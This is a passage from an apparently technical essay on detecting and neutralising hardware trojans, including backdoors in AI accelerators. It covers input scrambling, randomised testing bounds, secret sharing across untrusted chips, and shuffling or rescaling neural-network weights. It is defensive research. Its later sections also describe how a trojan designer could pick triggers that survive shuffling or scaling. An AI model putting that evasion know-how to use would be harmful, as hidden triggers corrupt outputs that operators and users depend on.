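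The chip has to save any data the circuit still needs and reload it after the reset. A trojan could hide its count in the saved data, but Waksman argues that the tests would have shown this as a wrong result. The trojan could also store the count in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power. He considers this impractical for most circuits because such memory needs a different design process that would attract attention. This argument is weaker for data-center accelerators, whose boards usually carry non-volatile memory for firmware.

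An operator can't reset individual circuits in a chip it has bought, but it can restart the whole chip. One restart a year would defeat the 56-bit counter described earlier, but not a trigger that reads the date from incoming data.

Against a secret input, the chip scrambles the data. This is easy for a circuit that only moves or stores data. The chip flips a random selection of bits on the way in and flips the same bits back on the way out. A circuit that computes is harder to protect, because the result has to survive the unscrambling. For a circuit that squares numbers, the chip can multiply the input $x$ by a random number $y$, let the circuit compute

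$$(xy)^2 = x^2y^2,$$

and divide by $y^2$. Protecting a multiplier takes seven extra adders. At widths of 32 to 64 bits, the result costs about as much as an unprotected multiplier, whereas using two multipliers and comparing them costs twice as much. Fully homomorphic encryption, which allows any computation on encrypted data, would protect every kind of circuit. But by Waksman's estimate, a typical server chip would have room for only about a hundred of its simplest useful gates.

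Scrambling fails if the trojan can work out the random bits. When an accomplice sends only zeros, the scrambled input is identical to the random bits, and the trojan might then be able to predict later bits if the random-number generator is weak. Waksman designed a code-breaking circuit to attack his own protection this way. The circuit's chance of success depended on its size, so a more effective one would be larger and easier to notice.

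The chip changes the order of operations to block triggers that depend on a sequence. For example, a trojan in a memory controller might wait for fifty reads in a set order. Fifty different reads have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders, so a random shuffle will practically never produce the one that sets off the trojan. When operations can't swap places, such as a write and a later read from the same address, the chip can insert dummy reads to break up the sequence without changing any result.

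Waksman applied these and older methods to a small microcontroller. The methods added about 7% to its area and power, and a version that scales to wider data added about another 8%. However, someone trustworthy has to add the protective circuits after everyone else has finished the design, and the factory has to build that design faithfully. An operator who suspects a finished chip has to scramble the data in software or on a separate device.

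### Why scrambling makes random tests informative

Random tests normally reveal little about the one input an accomplice will send. They become informative if scrambling makes every input, chosen or not, look to the chip like a random draw from the same distribution. Assume for now that the chip keeps no memory of earlier inputs. Every test and every real use then has the same probability $p$ of producing a wrong result. The chip passes $T$ tests with probability $(1-p)^T$, and it fails at least once in $n$ later uses with probability at most $np$. The chance of both is therefore

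$$P \le np\,(1-p)^T.$$

The designer can choose $p$. If it is large, the tests find the trojan, and if it is tiny, the trojan never fires. The right-hand side is largest at $p = 1/(T+1)$, which for large $T$ gives

$$P \lesssim \frac{n}{eT}.$$

With 10 million tests and 100,000 uses, this is 0.37%. In the earlier example of a data center with 10,000 chips, each chip handles 100,000 requests a day, so 10 million tests would take one chip 100 days. To get the same assurance for all billion requests in a day, the operator would need 100 billion tests, though it could divide them among identical chips.

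Scrambling also stops the attacker from choosing a target. A trojan with the best possible $p$ would hit a random request, which is unlikely to be the fraudulent payment or security review that the attacker cares about. A trojan triggered by a 128-bit pattern would pass every test but almost certainly never fire.

This argument fails if the trojan contains a counter. A chip that works correctly for its first 10 million runs and fails from then on will always pass 10 million tests. In *Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography*, Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues prove that no checking method can fix this if the operator has only one copy of the chip and no trusted source of correct answers once the chip is in use. Their trojan also stores the test inputs and keeps answering them correctly, so repeating old tests later does not expose it.

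### Hiding when the tests end

One remedy is to stop testing at a random moment. Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert (2016), in *Private Circuits III*, call the resulting method testing amplification. The tester runs each device a random number of times, between 1 and $t$, before putting it into service for at most $n$ runs. If the device can't distinguish tests from real runs, its first wrong result comes at a position in the sequence that doesn't depend on when the tests end. The attack succeeds only if the tests happened to end within the $n$ runs before that position, which has a probability of at most

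$$\frac{n}{t}.$$

With up to 10 million tests and 100,000 uses, the chance is at most 1%, whether the trojan uses a counter, an input or both.

The real inputs must look random to the device even if an accomplice chooses them. Dziembowski and colleagues achieve this with secret sharing, which splits a value among several devices so that no single device learns it. Bronchain, Dassy and colleagues (2018), in *Implementing Trojan-Resilient Hardware from (Mostly) Untrusted Components Designed by Colluding Manufacturers*, built a version with three devices and a small trusted circuit called the master. Write $\oplus$ for adding two numbers bit by bit without carrying. The devices generate random numbers $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ that satisfy

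$$\alpha_1 \oplus \alpha_2 \oplus \alpha_3 = 0.$$

To share a value $v$, the master gives device 1 $v \oplus \alpha_3$, device 2 $v \oplus \alpha_1$, and device 3 $v \oplus \alpha_2$. Each device also knows its own $\alpha$, but the two numbers it holds are random regardless of $v$. The devices can add shared values without communicating. To multiply two values, each device computes two products, combines them with another random number, and sends the result to the next device through the master.

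For more security, the master runs $\lambda$ such groups in parallel, each with its own random number of tests, and takes a majority vote. A wrong output then requires at least half the groups to fail during the same $n$ runs. There are at most $2^\lambda$ ways to choose which groups fail, so the probability is at most

$$\left(\frac{4n}{t}\right)^{\lceil \lambda/2\rceil}.$$

If each group has at most a 1% chance of failing, five groups reduce the bound to 0.0064%. Bronchain and colleagues give the bound in this form. Dziembowski and colleagues corrected the statement of their first theorem in 2020, after Bronchain and colleagues' study appeared.

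All $3\lambda$ devices can come from one dishonest manufacturer, and only the master has to be trustworthy. Bronchain and colleagues built one group from four FPGAs on a $120 board. The group encrypted about 2.4 million bits per second with the AES cipher. The table gives their projections for a system with faster connections.

| Testing time | Data encrypted afterwards | Untrusted devices | Chance of a wrong output | Gates in the master |
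|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,000 bits | 15 | 2⁻⁹² | 152 |
| 1 day | 1 million bits | 21 | 2⁻⁸² | 198 |
| 1 day | 1 billion bits | 51 | 2⁻⁸⁷ | 430 |
| 7 days | 1 billion bits | 39 | 2⁻⁸⁹ | 337 |

A very compact AES circuit has 2,400 gates, so inspecting the master should be much easier than inspecting the cipher. The main drawback is the testing required. At the projected speeds, encrypting a billion bits takes about half a minute, and the guarantee in the last row then expires after a week of tests.

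The method randomises the number of runs but not the calendar date, so a trojan in a device with its own clock could stay dormant until long after any plausible test. Bronchain and colleagues do not cover this case, because they consider only trojans that work through a device's normal inputs and outputs.

### Comparing untrusted copies

Chakraborty and colleagues look for a simpler method that works with ordinary chips, including ones the operator already owns. A small trusted circuit sends the same input to more than one copy of the chip and compares their outputs. Two copies with the same counter would normally start to fail together, so the tester first runs one of them a random number of times. The counters are then out of step, and the copies' outputs differ when one counter runs out first.

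This protects against a trojan whose only memory is a counter, but not against one that permanently switches the chip into a faulty mode after a secret input, because both copies receive that input together. The design that Chakraborty and colleagues prove secure therefore uses 12 copies and a random bit that decides which copies receive which input. It soon compares a copy that has received the trigger with one that hasn't.

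If the tester can run each copy up to $T$ times, the design guarantees that it will almost certainly detect any trojan that corrupts much more than one output in $T$. No design of this type can do much better, because a trojan that fires on one random input in $T$ passes $T$ tests 37% of the time. With 10 million tests, the guarantee would still allow on the order of 100 wrong answers a day out of a billion. The guarantee also assumes that inputs are drawn independently from a single distribution, so it doesn't cover an accomplice who sends a chosen prompt. The method is therefore useful against mass corruption, but a rarely triggered trojan can escape detection.

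Chakraborty and colleagues conjecture that two copies are enough. The operator would send most requests to one copy, chosen at random, and a small random share to both. This is spot-checking with a second chip that nobody has to trust. If the share is $1/\sqrt{T}$, or about one request in 3,200 after 10 million tests, a trojan triggered by a counter or a secret input would have roughly a $1/\sqrt{T}$ chance of escaping detection and corrupting almost every later answer. They have not proved that no better attack exists.

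### Different programs on the same processor

An operator with only one kind of processor can vary the programs it runs instead. In *Software Variants for Hardware Trojan Detection and Resilience in COTS Processors*, Hasan, Cruz and colleagues (2021) compiled the same code several times with different optimization settings. The variants compute the same function with different instructions in a different order, so a rare combination of signals inside the processor may occur during one variant but not another. The processor runs two variants in turn and compares their results. If they differ, it runs a third and takes the majority answer.

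In a simulated 32-bit processor, 18,742 combinations of four rarely active signals occurred while the first variant ran. Only 2,830 of these, or 15%, occurred again when the second variant ran. Combinations of more signals were less likely to recur.

Hasan and colleagues then added nine trojans, one at a time, to another processor's design and ran an encryption program on it. The comparison detected eight of them, and the majority vote gave the correct answer for six. Five of the nine fired in both variants, but four of those still caused a mismatch because they affected the two results differently. The fifth went undetected because it changed the plaintext the same way in both variants, which then produced the same wrong answer.

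Running everything twice at least roughly doubles the running time, and the method has no advantage over ordinary sampling if the processor runs the second variant for only 1% of the work. The method also doesn't cover trojans in the processor's cache, because the cache may receive the same data from every variant. A trojan in an accelerator could also escape detection if it is triggered by a secret pattern in the data, since changing the instructions doesn't necessarily change the numbers that reach the multipliers.

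### Shuffling a neural network

Waksman worked with a microcontroller, Bronchain and colleagues with ciphers, and Hasan and colleagues with ordinary programs, so their results don't show how well scrambling would protect an AI accelerator. But a neural network offers an easy way to rearrange the numbers. The order of the units within a layer is arbitrary, so the operator can shuffle them and rearrange the weights to match. Let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the weights of two successive layers, $P$ a matrix that shuffles the units between them, and $\sigma$ a function that the network applies to each unit separately. Then

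$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1x) = (W_2P^{\mathsf T})\,\sigma(PW_1x).$$

The operator can store the weights in shuffled form and draw a new shuffle each time it loads the model, so individual requests need no extra computation.

Suppose the comparator from the earlier example reads a layer of 4,096 numbers in groups of eight. The chance that a shuffle puts eight chosen numbers into one group in the right order is about

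$$\frac{512}{4096^8} = 2^{-87},$$

or one in 10²⁶. The accomplice can't compensate by changing the prompt without knowing the shuffle.

Shuffling would probably work against some of the published trojans. Warnecke and colleagues' trojan replaces 30 weights as they enter the chip. If it finds them by position, it would replace the wrong ones after a shuffle. The backdoor would stop working, and the misplaced weights might change enough ordinary scores for spot checks to find them. Shuffling would also make the trojan that Amgain and colleagues designed monitor the wrong neurons.

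An image network needs neighbouring pixels to stay together, so the operator can't shuffle the picture, and the fractal that triggers Zhao and colleagues' memory trojan would still work. Shuffling has no effect on a counter like the one Ahmed and colleagues used. To stop that counter with restarts, the operator would have to restart the chip after every four requests.

A trojan designer who expects shuffling could choose a trigger that doesn't depend on position, such as the sum of a layer's values. Reordering the requests in a batch disables even fewer triggers, because the numbers within each request stay the same. It might stop a trojan triggered by several requests in a certain order, but the words in a prompt have to stay in order, so a secret phrase still arrives intact.

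Shuffling can also help spot checks. If the re-run uses a different shuffle, a position-dependent trigger should fire in at most one of the two runs, even if both use the same chip. But the next layer then adds its numbers in a different order and rounds differently, so the comparison must allow for small differences.

Scaling avoids the rounding problem in networks that use ReLU, a common function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The operator can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a power of two and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. In floating-point arithmetic this changes only the exponents, so the final result is bit-for-bit identical unless a number becomes too large or too small to represent. If the operator randomly chooses one of 16 scales for each unit, all eight numbers in a pattern keep their original scales in only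 about one of every four billion draws.

The designer could respond by ignoring the exponents. In bfloat16 that leaves seven bits per number, or 56 bits for the whole pattern. With 10,000 chips each making a billion random comparisons a second, as assumed earlier, such a trigger would fire by accident about every two hours. Watching more numbers would make accidental firings rare again but would need a larger circuit.

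Neither shuffling nor scaling makes the inputs look random in the way the testing bounds require, because a prompt can still control, for example, how active a layer is. Secret sharing could do this for the matrix multiplications. The operator draws a random vector $r$, sends $x-r$ to one accelerator and $r$ to another, and adds the results on a trusted computer:

$$W(x-r) + Wr = Wx.$$

If the accelerators use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, each one receives uniformly random inputs whatever the prompt contains. Tests with random inputs and the same weights then match real use, as long as the two accelerators can't communicate. The scheme doubles the accelerators' work, and the trusted computer has to perform every operation between the matrix multiplications. The operator also has to convert the model to whole numbers, because adding a large random number to a floating-point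 value would round away most of the value's digits.
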